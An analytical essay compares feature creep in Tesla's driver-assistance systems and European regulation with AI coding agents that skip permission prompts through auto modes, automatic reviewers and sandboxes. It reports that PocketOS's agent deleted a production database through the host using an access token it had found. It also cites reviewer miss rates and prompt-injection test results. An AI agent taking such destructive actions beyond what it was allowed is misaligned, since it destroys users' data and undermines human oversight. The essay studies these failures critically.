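Google ran into the problem of inattentive drivers before Tesla sold Autopilot. In 2012 it let employees use its self-driving system on the highway part of their commute. They promised to watch the road the whole time and knew a camera was filming them, but they stopped paying attention anyway. Google later described one employee who turned around while the car was going 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with.

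The company abandoned the idea of a highway system supervised by commuters and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Waymo, which grew out of the project, confines its driverless service to areas that it has mapped in detail and where it believes the cars can drive without help. Nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, so an inattentive passenger is no longer a hazard.

This took years of extra development, and customers outside the mapped area can't use the system. It also shifts the burden to the maker, who has to judge where the car can cope. Even on a well-mapped street, the car can still misjudge a pedestrian.

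### Sandboxes for agents

A sandbox, unlike a mapped service area, keeps an agent's mistakes from spreading beyond its boundary without implying that the agent is competent inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox as isolating shell commands from the network and most of the file system. The agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Kiro's optional local sandbox also blocks outgoing network traffic unless the user allows it.

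A sandbox's boundary holds whatever the agent tries, so the software needs to ask for permission less often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure of 84% fewer permission prompts with its sandbox. Fewer prompts reduce approval fatigue, and no one has to trust a second model's judgement.

Confining the system takes ongoing maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but says that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Software work constantly needs both, to download packages or deploy a website. Each exception the user adds makes the sandbox more useful but less confining, and after a few months the user may no longer know what the agent can reach.

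PocketOS's agent deleted the production database by sending a request to the hosting company, so a sandbox with no network access would have stopped it. But an agent working on a company's hosted systems may well need to contact the host. Its owner would then have to allow that address and rely on an access token with narrower permissions.

A sandbox also leaves the project folder exposed, and the valuable files are often there. By default, Codex's optional reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, so it wouldn't review an edit that overwrites good code inside it. The user needs backups or version control to recover that code.

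Caper, a research system described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a sandbox to give the reviewer better information. The paper notes that identical commands can do different things. `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with the network off, records what changed and sends the reviewer a short report. It keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier copy.

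The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for concealed something destructive. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer. Caper blocked only 2% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Both setups used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison isolates what the reviewer gained from seeing effects, but it doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

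The median approval in the other benchmark took 3.2 seconds, which is tolerable for an agent but too slow for a car. Caper can undo only what happens inside its copy, so it can't recall an email or restore a database on somebody else's server. A tool that behaves well during the trial run might also misbehave later.

### What each response needs

| Response | What has to be true for it to work | What can still go wrong |
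|---|---|---|
| Monitor the person | The sensor measures something close to attention, and a warning leaves time to act | The person watches but trusts the system, or the hazard develops too fast |
| Replace the check | The reviewer can see an action's effects and tell what the user agreed to | Dangerous actions skip review, or the reviewer mistakes a vague request for consent |
| Confine the system | Someone sets the limits beforehand, and the job fits inside them | The agent damages what it is allowed to reach, or the user keeps adding exceptions |

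Timing is the hardest requirement for monitoring to meet. In 50 of the 109 frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds. A reminder that begins only after a spell of inattention will often come too late to prevent such crashes. An AI agent can wait indefinitely for its user, so monitoring might work better for agents than it has for drivers. A developer could borrow the tester experiment's method by occasionally showing users a harmless fake of a dangerous command, then tell those who approve it what they missed. This would measure whether people read the prompts, which an approval rate can't, but it would add prompts to a system that already has too many.

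Confining the system requires the least human attention during the work and the most effort beforehand. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Developers apparently want limits they can rely on, but someone has to set them, and the person best placed to do that often installed the agent to save time.

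## Commercial pressure and the demand for convenience

Carmakers and agent developers both sell relief from tedious work, and every check they keep leaves the user with some of that work. This suggests that both kinds of feature creep have a common cause. A company that loosens a check can sell the product to more people and get fewer complaints, which gives its rivals a reason to follow. Alternatively, the systems may have improved and needed less checking. Both explanations predict looser checks over time, so distinguishing them requires details such as when a company loosened a check and for which customers.

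### Subscriptions and Musk's pay award

Tesla made Full Self-Driving subscription-only on 14 February 2026. Buyers had been able to pay $8,000 once or $99 a month, and Musk gave no reason for the switch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). At the monthly rate, a subscriber takes nearly seven years to pay $8,000. Tesla loses the remaining payments if a subscriber tires of attention warnings and cancels, whereas it keeps the full price if an owner who paid up front stops using the system. Subscriptions therefore give the company more reason to avoid annoying drivers.

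Musk has a personal stake as well. His 2025 pay award could bring him up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years, according to Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in an interview that the award has 12 tranches, with market-value goals rising from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion (Tesla, 2025). The award also has operational milestones, including 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions.

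Tesla had 1.1 million Full Self-Driving subscribers at the end of 2025, up 38% in a year (George, 2026, *Tesla Says It Has 1.1 Million Full Self-Driving Subscribers, Amid Controveries*). The figures in the table below come from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from Lambert (2026), *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*.

| Quarter | Active subscriptions | Added in the quarter |
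|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 million | 90,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 60,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 million | 180,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 200,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | 260,000 |

Many of these people bought the system outright, some of them years ago, and don't subscribe. Tesla follows the pay award's definition, which counts them as long as the car is still active. The switch to subscriptions may make the milestone slightly harder to reach, because subscribers who cancel drop out of the count. If Tesla keeps adding 260,000 a quarter, it will pass 10 million in 2034, within the award's ten years.

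About half of the 1.74 million now pay monthly. In *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, Stumpf estimates that these 875,000 people pay about $1.04 billion a year, assuming that everyone pays the US price and nobody leaves. That would be only 1% of Tesla's revenue over the four quarters to June 2026, which was about $104 billion. But operating income over the same period was about $4.4 billion, and supplying the software to one more car costs little, so the subscriptions matter much more to Tesla's profit than to its sales.

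Tesla also reports that more than 75% of new cars delivered in North America in the third quarter came with a subscription, up from 55% in the second. Lambert notes that the company doesn't define this figure. Every new car comes with a free month, and Tesla hasn't disclosed how many people cancel. Cancellations would be more informative than sign-ups because they could show whether drivers unsubscribe when the car repeatedly alerts them.

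Past sales create a different pressure. Lambert points out that Tesla sold the system to hundreds of thousands of owners, for up to $15,000, on the promise that their cars would drive without supervision. Tesla has not yet delivered this, and each reduction in what the driver has to do brings the system closer to what those owners paid for.

General Motors is the best evidence against the idea that revenue alone explains why carmakers loosen limits on driver assistance. It also expects subscriptions to drive its future revenue, yet it confines Super Cruise to mapped highways. Tesla had nearly twice as many subscribers at the end of 2025, so the restriction may be costing General Motors sales, but the company has kept it. The 2025 pay award also can't explain why Tesla dropped the lane-change confirmation in 2019, though Tesla wanted to sell cars then too.

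### What longer runs are worth to an agent's developer

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Much of that increase comes from removing permission prompts. An agent that used to stop every five minutes, mostly for permission prompts, might now stop every 45 minutes without doing the work any better.

Whether longer runs make money for the developer depends on how the customer pays. Customers who connect to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface pay for the text the model reads and writes, so longer runs increase their bills. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a usage allowance, so longer runs use more of Anthropic's computing power but bring in no extra income unless the subscriber upgrades to a larger plan. Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to leave its models "running for hours on large tasks",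 but gives no figures for the effect on income.

Anthropic changed the default first for subscribers and only later for customers who pay by usage, which doesn't suggest it was trying to collect more usage fees quickly. On 7 August 2026 it also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the extra text that the automatic reviewer processes. Amazon charges Kiro users for reviewed actions, but users avoid that charge if they turn on `trust-all-tools`, so the riskier setting is also cheaper. Anthropic removed a similar incentive from auto mode at its own expense, though a company might do that simply to get more people using the product.

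Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto-mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This correlation could arise even if auto mode had no effect on output, because busy developers may well be the first to turn off permission prompts. Suppose that busy developers ship ten pull requests a week and everyone else ships five. If half of auto-mode users are busy developers, auto-mode users average 7.5. If only a fifth of other users are, those users average 6, and the gap is exactly 25%.

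Pull requests also vary in size and quality, so 25% more of them may not mean 25% more useful work. But the figure does show what Anthropic thinks its customers will pay for. Managers who believe the figure have a reason to want the prompts removed, even if their developers don't mind them.

### What drivers want to do with the time

In October 2025 an analyst asked Musk whether Tesla would have to stimulate demand or give up some profit to sell more cars. IndustryWeek's *Musk Says Tesla Ready to Ramp Output* (2025) reports that the company's quarterly profit had fallen 37% in a year and that a $7,500 tax credit for buyers had just expired. Musk replied that demand would be "pretty nutty" and named texting in the car as the "killer app". If Tesla could tell people they may text the whole time, he said, "anyone who can buy the car will buy the car". The exchange is in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA)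 Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Musk was talking about a car "so good" that nobody had to watch it, and he soon turned to unsupervised driving. Over the next six weeks he applied the idea to the car Tesla was already selling. At the shareholder meeting in November, he said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, "because that's really what people want to do". He expected to allow it within a month or two, after a close look at the safety statistics. On 4 December an X user asked whether drivers could text with version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving, which still required supervision. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

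Rogelberg (2025) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. In the Model Y manual, Tesla told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features and said the car would display a reminder if its cabin camera detected one. Musk did not specify in his reply which traffic he meant.

Musk is probably right about what people want, given how often drivers in the field studies picked up their phones. But he offered no evidence that permission to text sells cars. Tesla added three times as many subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026 as in the quarter before, but two other changes could explain the increase. Tesla had just given North American owners a 30-day free trial. It also ended outright sales in mid-February, and some owners may have hurried to buy before the deadline.

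### What programmers do about prompts

Giri and Raina quote two users of Amazon's Kiro who complained about approval requests. One said that constantly having to approve actions during long tasks "kills momentum", and the other was "really tired of approving every single request". Amazon chose these complaints from its public issue tracker to introduce a feature that addresses them, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the frustration is.

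Users' behaviour is better evidence of the demand for convenience, because many have loosened the checks themselves. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, according to Anthropic. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code, and 13.4% in Kiro's command-line tool, with the checks off.

In the 62%, someone who once told the agent to stop asking about a test command counts the same as someone who only uses bypass mode. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a fairly small group of users could account for it. If a tenth of users always start in bypass mode and each run three times as many sessions as other users, they produce 30 of every 120 sessions, or 25%.

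Some of the demand comes from badly chosen approval prompts. An Amazon employee who tested Kiro's new reviewer said a simple job that had needed 15 approvals now needed none. Those 15 included `ls`, a command that lists the files in a folder. Users can reasonably want fewer prompts like that and still want a check on a command that deletes a database.

Kai Zhou's home-made reviewer at Nuro is unusually clear evidence of user demand, because he wasn't selling it to anyone. Vorwerck writes that the company's engineers hated having to attend to permission prompts, but that skipping permissions entirely was too dangerous to allow on security and legal grounds. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, wanted looser checks for most work but set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. His employer also made auto mode the default for all 550 staff,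 so many of them didn't make the decision themselves.

### The case for a safer middle setting

Anthropic and Amazon both use a version of the harm-reduction argument from public health. Some people will do something risky whatever they are told, so it is better to offer them a less risky way to do it. In the companies' version, users who are fed up with prompts will turn off every check, so it is better to offer them an automatic reviewer that at least examines the agent's actions.

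The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise use bypass mode. Chad Kunsman at Gusto says he chose auto mode because he wanted the pace of bypass mode without the exposure. But careful users may switch too, and they would be less protected than before. Suppose that an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions to each kind of user, and that a very careful person lets 5 through. Bypass mode lets all 100 through. A reviewer that misses 17%, as Anthropic's did in its March tests, lets 17 through.

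- A bypass user who switches to the reviewer avoids 83 dangerous actions.
- A careful user who switches suffers 12 more.

One bypass user who switches therefore offsets nearly seven careful ones. If the careful users also give their agents twice as much work once the prompts are gone, each suffers 29 more, and one bypass user offsets just under three of them. At the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on deliberately ambiguous tasks, it takes four bypass users to offset one careful user.

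The argument supports offering a middle setting more clearly than it supports making that setting the default. The argument is about people who had made bypass mode their default, but with its August change, Anthropic at most asked them about switching. The change did more for the many users with very broad "don't ask again" rules, which auto mode suspends.

A direct test would be whether bypass mode becomes less popular once the reviewer is available. Anthropic gives the 25% share without an earlier figure for comparison. If bypass mode's share held steady while prompted sessions disappeared, auto mode would mainly be replacing human checks, including some good ones.

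### Can a carmaker make the same argument?

In the October call, Musk said that people text at the wheel anyway, that this was causing more accidents worldwide, and that Autopilot "dramatically improves the safety here". The first part is hard to dispute. NHTSA counted 3,275 deaths from distracted driving in the United States in 2023, and a driver looking at a phone is presumably safer if the car can hold its lane and brake.

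However, permission to text helps only drivers who would otherwise switch the system off first, perhaps to escape the warnings. Drivers who already text with it on have its protection anyway. Permission may also tempt drivers who had been watching the road to start texting. Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive driver using the system has a crash risk of 1, a texting driver using it has a risk of 4, and a texting driver without it has a risk of 10. If permission persuades ten texting drivers to leave the system on, total risk falls by 60, but twenty attentive drivers who start texting would add the 60 back.

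Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and Tesla's existing safety data won't provide them. Alexandra Mueller, a senior research scientist at IIHS, told Rogelberg that if drivers may text, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Earlier assessments assumed that the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

Unlike auto mode, Musk's version also puts nothing in the person's place. It removes the driver's attention and leaves only the system the driver was meant to check. A car would be closer to auto mode if it let the driver text only on certain roads at certain speeds, recognised when those conditions were about to end, and gave several seconds' warning. That is roughly Level 3. Under "depending on context of surrounding traffic", the driver has to judge the context while looking at a phone, even though the phrase sounds like a Level 3 condition.

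Carmakers could make a more modest harm-reduction argument. When the camera detects a phone, the car could slow down and leave a bigger gap while it warns the driver, so that drivers who ignore the warning are less dangerous. Carmakers would be accepting that some drivers will misbehave, without giving the rest permission to do so.

### Rivals and product names

Between March and November 2026, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cursor and Amazon all released ways to skip permission prompts, and OpenAI's Codex had one by July. One Amazon employee welcomed Kiro's version because it "closes a major feature gap", suggesting that Kiro had fallen behind.

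Better technology could explain the same timing without any competition. Automatic reviewers need a language model that is good, fast and cheap enough to check thousands of small actions, and once one existed, several companies could use it. Kiro's reviewer, for example, runs on an Anthropic model, and its median review takes less than a second. Competition and better technology probably both played a part, but it's impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

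Competition can also push towards safety. When Anthropic announced its new default, it published a comparison with Codex that it had commissioned from a testing firm, Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. This is weak evidence about the reviewers, because the same Claude models let through only 0.09% in bypass mode, so nearly all of the difference came from the models. But Anthropic presented resistance to attack as something customers will compare, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review a week earlier.

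A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing by overstating for years what Autopilot and Full Self-Driving could do, George reports. By late January, Tesla had dropped the Autopilot name from its standard driver-assistance features. It had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving after California regulators accused it of misleading customers, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

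Tesla's advertising still emphasizes independence more than supervision. In March 2026 it reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying the system, which it said "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted another, of a 93-year-old who uses the system to visit her family. Osmonbekov quotes Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, who objects that slow reactions or poor eyesight would make someone "a poor backup for the software". White has a professional interest in such cases, but his objection follows from Tesla's own condition that an attentive driver must supervise. Tesla could answer that many older people will drive regardless and are better off with help. This is again a harm-reduction argument, and its strength depends on how many of the system's older users would otherwise have stopped driving.

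Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the command that turns off Claude Code's permission checks. A carmaker would be unlikely to do this. But the command is a flag for one setting, not the name of a product on sale, and Anthropic has little to gain from making bypass mode attractive. The setting it wants people to use has the blander name "auto mode". Microsoft gave the name "Autopilot" to a mode in which agents approve their own actions, less than two months after news that Tesla had dropped the name.

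A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode despite its blunt label. The label may still deter some users, and the rest can't easily claim that they misunderstood it. Drivers who took the name "Full Self-Driving" literally could make that claim more credibly.

### Telling pressure from progress

If companies loosen checks because their systems have improved, the evidence of improvement should come first. In November 2025, before Tesla had finished looking at the statistics, Musk gave a date for allowing drivers to text, though Tesla may have had reassuring data of its own by then. The month before, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving cars that ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. It covered more than 50 reports and nearly three million cars. Anthropic did better. It tested auto mode for several months, published the results a week before changing the default, and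 had already made it the default for its own staff. But it designed the tests itself and chose which results to publish.

A company's decision to hold back is informative if the company gave something up by doing so. Anthropic left Enterprise customers on the old default in August to give their administrators time to review the change, then switched them about six weeks later. The reviewer was no more dangerous at a large company than on an individual's laptop, so either large customers waited longer for a safer default or individuals were exposed first to a riskier one. It seems Enterprise customers got the delay because they have administrators who would object. Amazon's decision to leave its reviewer off by default looks more like caution about the feature itself, as does Anthropic's rule that auto mode must never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user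 asks.

Musk said in the October call that Tesla would keep a safety driver in its robotaxis for perhaps three months in each new city, even if regulators didn't require it, because one bad trip in 10,000 is a problem. Tesla launched the service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July 2026, and according to its Q2 2026 update, rides there were unsupervised that same month. Tesla may have tested with safety drivers before opening to the public, but the launch doesn't look much like the three-month plan Musk described.

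Better data would settle some of this. Tesla could publish cancellations before and after each change to its attention warnings, along with crash rates for the same cars. If cancellations fell and crashes didn't, convenience would be the likelier reason for the change. Anthropic's staggered rollout also allows a comparison, because for six weeks in August and September Team customers had the new default and Enterprise customers didn't. Comparing the changes in each group's output, spending and harmful actions over those weeks would give a much better estimate of auto mode's effect than the 25% figure does, and Anthropic already has most of the records needed.

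## Who decides on the next step, and who pays when it goes wrong

In Europe, a carmaker must convince a public authority before it drops a confirmation step. In the United States, it can release the change and deal with the regulator afterwards. Developers of AI agents can make most permission changes without anyone's approval, although their customers and operating system makers can refuse some of them. The two industries also differ in who bears the losses from a mistake. A jury ordered Tesla to pay part of the damages for a fatal crash, while PocketOS had to start repairing its deleted database itself.

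### Permission in stages under UN Regulation 171

Europe's rules for Level 2 systems come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries elsewhere. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024. It recognises three ways for a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to begin:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands it without any suggestion from the car.
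- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes it and waits. If the driver doesn't agree, nothing happens.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives the driver enough notice to react and then goes ahead.

Tesla launched Navigate on Autopilot with driver-confirmed lane changes in 2018 and offered system-initiated ones in the United States from April 2019. UNECE's 2024 regulation set conditions for manoeuvres that the driver starts or confirms, but its section on system-initiated manoeuvres contained only the word "Reserved". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, UNECE's World Forum later voted 41 to 0 to delete references to system-initiated manoeuvres that might be misread as permission.

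Even after the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the regulation forbids the car from starting it if the target lane is blocked, if the reason for the manoeuvre has gone, or while the car is warning the driver to pay attention.

UNECE widened these permissions through numbered series of amendments. The 01 series, summarised in UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), covers system-initiated manoeuvres and lets a car operate without prompting the driver to hold the wheel. No country objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). That was more than six years after Tesla took the same step in the United States.

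UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) summarises the 02 series, which extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and to periods when the car doesn't require hands on the wheel. This implies that the 01 series allowed them only on highways and with hands on the wheel. The rules define a highway as a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

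| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Manoeuvres the car may start by itself | Hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 2024 | None | No |
| 01 series | Binding since September 2025 | On highways, hands on the wheel | On highways |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026, not yet binding | On highways with hands off; on all roads with hands on | On highways |

The World Forum adopted the 02 series at the same session as a new regulation for cars that drive without supervision, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). If the 02 series follows the same timetable as the 01 series, it will become binding around January 2027.

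Another proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), is a draft supplement to the older 01 series that would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in May China's expert called the concept incompatible with Chinese road classes, France's said it was meant only for the 02 series, and Norway's asked what it would do for safety. The working party still sent an amended version to the World Forum for a November vote.

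### Too close to automated driving?

The working party endorsed the 02 series in January 2026, less than four months after the 01 series became binding. That left hardly any time to learn how drivers behave when the car starts manoeuvres by itself. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's delegate raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase adds new uses and isn't meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said that he expected the regulation to improve safety and that he would welcome data.

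The UN process therefore looks somewhat like feature creep, with permissions widening in steps on a drafting schedule. But each step is public, and governments have to vote for it and get six months to object. Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring in the 02 series but stated a reservation, warning that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. A driver whose hands are free and whose car initiates overtaking has little to do except watch, but doesn't get the guaranteed warning that lets a Level 3 user look away.

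The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road-safety group, makes a similar objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Frank Mütze, its automation specialist, argues that the driver stays fully responsible in law while doing a job people do badly. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead, but ETSC points out that someone can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind, and that drivers are likely to supervise less as a system gets better. The Volvo employees who watched their cars drive into an object show that this is a practical problem.

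There is still a reasonable case for the regulation. It requires cars to monitor the driver, escalate their warnings and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* says that manufacturers must also explain the system's limits in advertising and at dealerships, and that common standards help European manufacturers sell abroad. The harm-reduction argument applies here too, but it supports the monitoring rules more than it supports hands-off driving, because a regulator could require both the same monitoring and hands on the wheel.

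### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) describes 18 months of testing against more than 400 requirements. Tesla supplied data from 1.6 million kilometres on European roads and carried out 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations. First-time users must complete a tutorial and quiz.

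In June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gave the distance as 1.8 million kilometres. RDW had also done more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and its data experts had reviewed Tesla's statistics.

The original 1.6 million kilometres is about a million miles, twice the distance Tesla cited when it dropped the lane-change confirmation in 2019. That is still too little to show whether the system makes crashes more or less common. The track tests and the long list of requirements are better grounds for the decision. RDW also compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it. If trained employees drove the test cars, the comparison probably made the system look better than it would with owners driving, because owners are likely to be less careful.

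RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. At the US average, that distance would produce about 31 police-reported crashes and 0.17 deaths. Avoiding all 31 crashes would be impressive, but RDW may have left out minor crashes or ones it didn't blame on the system. Zero deaths would be expected even at the average rate. The cars also averaged only 600 kilometres each, some of it possibly with the system off, and drivers' habits tend to change as they get used to a system.

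Popa reports that the safety assessment has been confidential since Tesla asked for that in 2024, so outsiders can't check the details. RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. Six days after the decision, ETSC sent RDW a letter, which it announced in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver so strictly, but by June RDW had softened this to "at least as safe". Tesla could let RDW publish the crash and takeover rates behind that comparison without revealing its source code.

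### How one country's approval spreads

The approval relies on an exemption because the system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171 (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets a member state approve technology that the common rules don't yet cover. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other member states can recognise it (heise, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). Twelve had done so by early December (Jakobi, 2026). The first five did no tests of their own, Popa reports, so their drivers rely on a Dutch assessment that the public can't read.

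EU-wide approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Officials moved the next discussion to 15 December after two meetings without a vote, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Stan reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026) that Germany's transport minister supports a quick approval. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months, according to Jakobi.

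Tesla has already narrowed what the system may do because it needs votes. The system could once exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, for example by driving at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut that margin to 10%. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, which brings the system closer to complying with Regulation 171, which bars a default setting above the limit. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier.

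Tesla has also renamed the system in Europe, as it did earlier in the United States. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) uses the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. According to Jakobi, the European Commission still wants further safety changes before any EU-wide release.

### Release first, investigate later

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. American customers could use Full Self-Driving from late 2020, more than five years before the Dutch could. NHTSA opened its Summon investigation after owners had reported crashes, and the 2023 Autopilot recall came years after the feature's release. Osmonbekov reports that the agency's current investigation of Full Self-Driving and traffic laws began with six reports of cars that ran a red light and hit another vehicle. Four of the crashes caused injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the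 driver had a warning or enough time to respond, which a European authority would examine before approving the system.

In the United States, manufacturers have to report crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls. ETSC would like Europe to copy this advantage, and argues that it is "driving blind" without a central agency that does the same.

Europe has some reporting. Under the 02 series, manufacturers must tell the approval authority about serious crashes, which Regulation 171 defines as those that injure someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag or similar device. RDW requires Tesla to file its regular reports monthly instead of annually. But those reports go to the authority that approved the car, so RDW has to judge evidence that its own decision was wrong.

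Neither method can replace the other. A test programme of a million miles is far too short to measure a death rate. Later crash reports can reveal rare failures, but people other than Tesla's customers bear the risk while the reports accumulate. A sensible system would require both methods and limit early approval to certain roads or a set number of cars until the first results came in.

### The Benavides verdict

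Courts can make a carmaker pay even when it insists that the driver was in charge. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a Model S on Autopilot had driven through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it; she was killed and he was seriously injured. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

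The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. In November 2026 a crash lawyer quoted by Osmonbekov was still citing the verdict as a possible precedent.

The jury evidently agreed that an inattentive driver was mostly to blame, but not that this cleared Tesla. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, made the award nearly six times Tesla's share of the losses. Even so, $243 million is only about 12 weeks of the Full Self-Driving subscription revenue that Stumpf estimates. The award also came six years after the crash, too late to affect Tesla's decisions about the version of Autopilot involved.

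### Who can say no to an agent's new permission

Anthropic relied on its own tests when it made auto mode the default, and it did not need an official's permission. Outside researchers can also test an automatic reviewer, as Ji and colleagues did, but a bad result would not have stopped the release.

A company's administrators are the closest equivalent to an approval authority because they control defaults and modes. Unlike a distant regulator, they know which systems an agent could damage. But they mostly rely on the developer's evidence. Someone who buys a subscription for personal use also has no administrator to refuse on their behalf.

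Operating systems provide another check. Pandey (2026) reports in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* that Apple plans stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives a program access to most of a user's files. Such controls can apply to every agent on the computer, whatever its developer's default. However, Apple isn't certifying that any agent is safe. The user still decides, and may approve this request as automatically as the others. A Mac setting also can't restrict an access token for a remote service, such as the one PocketOS's agent found, which would have worked from any computer.

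Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and intervene or stop the system. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the duty won't cover most of the changes to coding agents. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, so an agent meant for screening job applicants would be covered, while one that maintains a shop's website generally wouldn't. Article 14 also ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A developer of another high-risk system could argue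 that a good automatic reviewer and a working stop button are enough.

US state laws on frontier AI don't set permission defaults either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered incidents include cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so a developer might have to consider unattended agents in its risk plan. But the law doesn't require a permission prompt before an agent deletes a database, and losing one company's bookings is far below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act also targets severe harm and has no rule about when an agent must ask permission.

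### Who bears the loss

The contract matters most when an agent damages its own user's data. The OpenAI terms that took effect in December 2024 for individual users outside Europe capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is at most $240. A customer who lost a production database would have to recover the rest from insurance, persuade a court not to apply the cap, or bear the loss. Large companies can negotiate better terms, but small ones often accept the standard contract.

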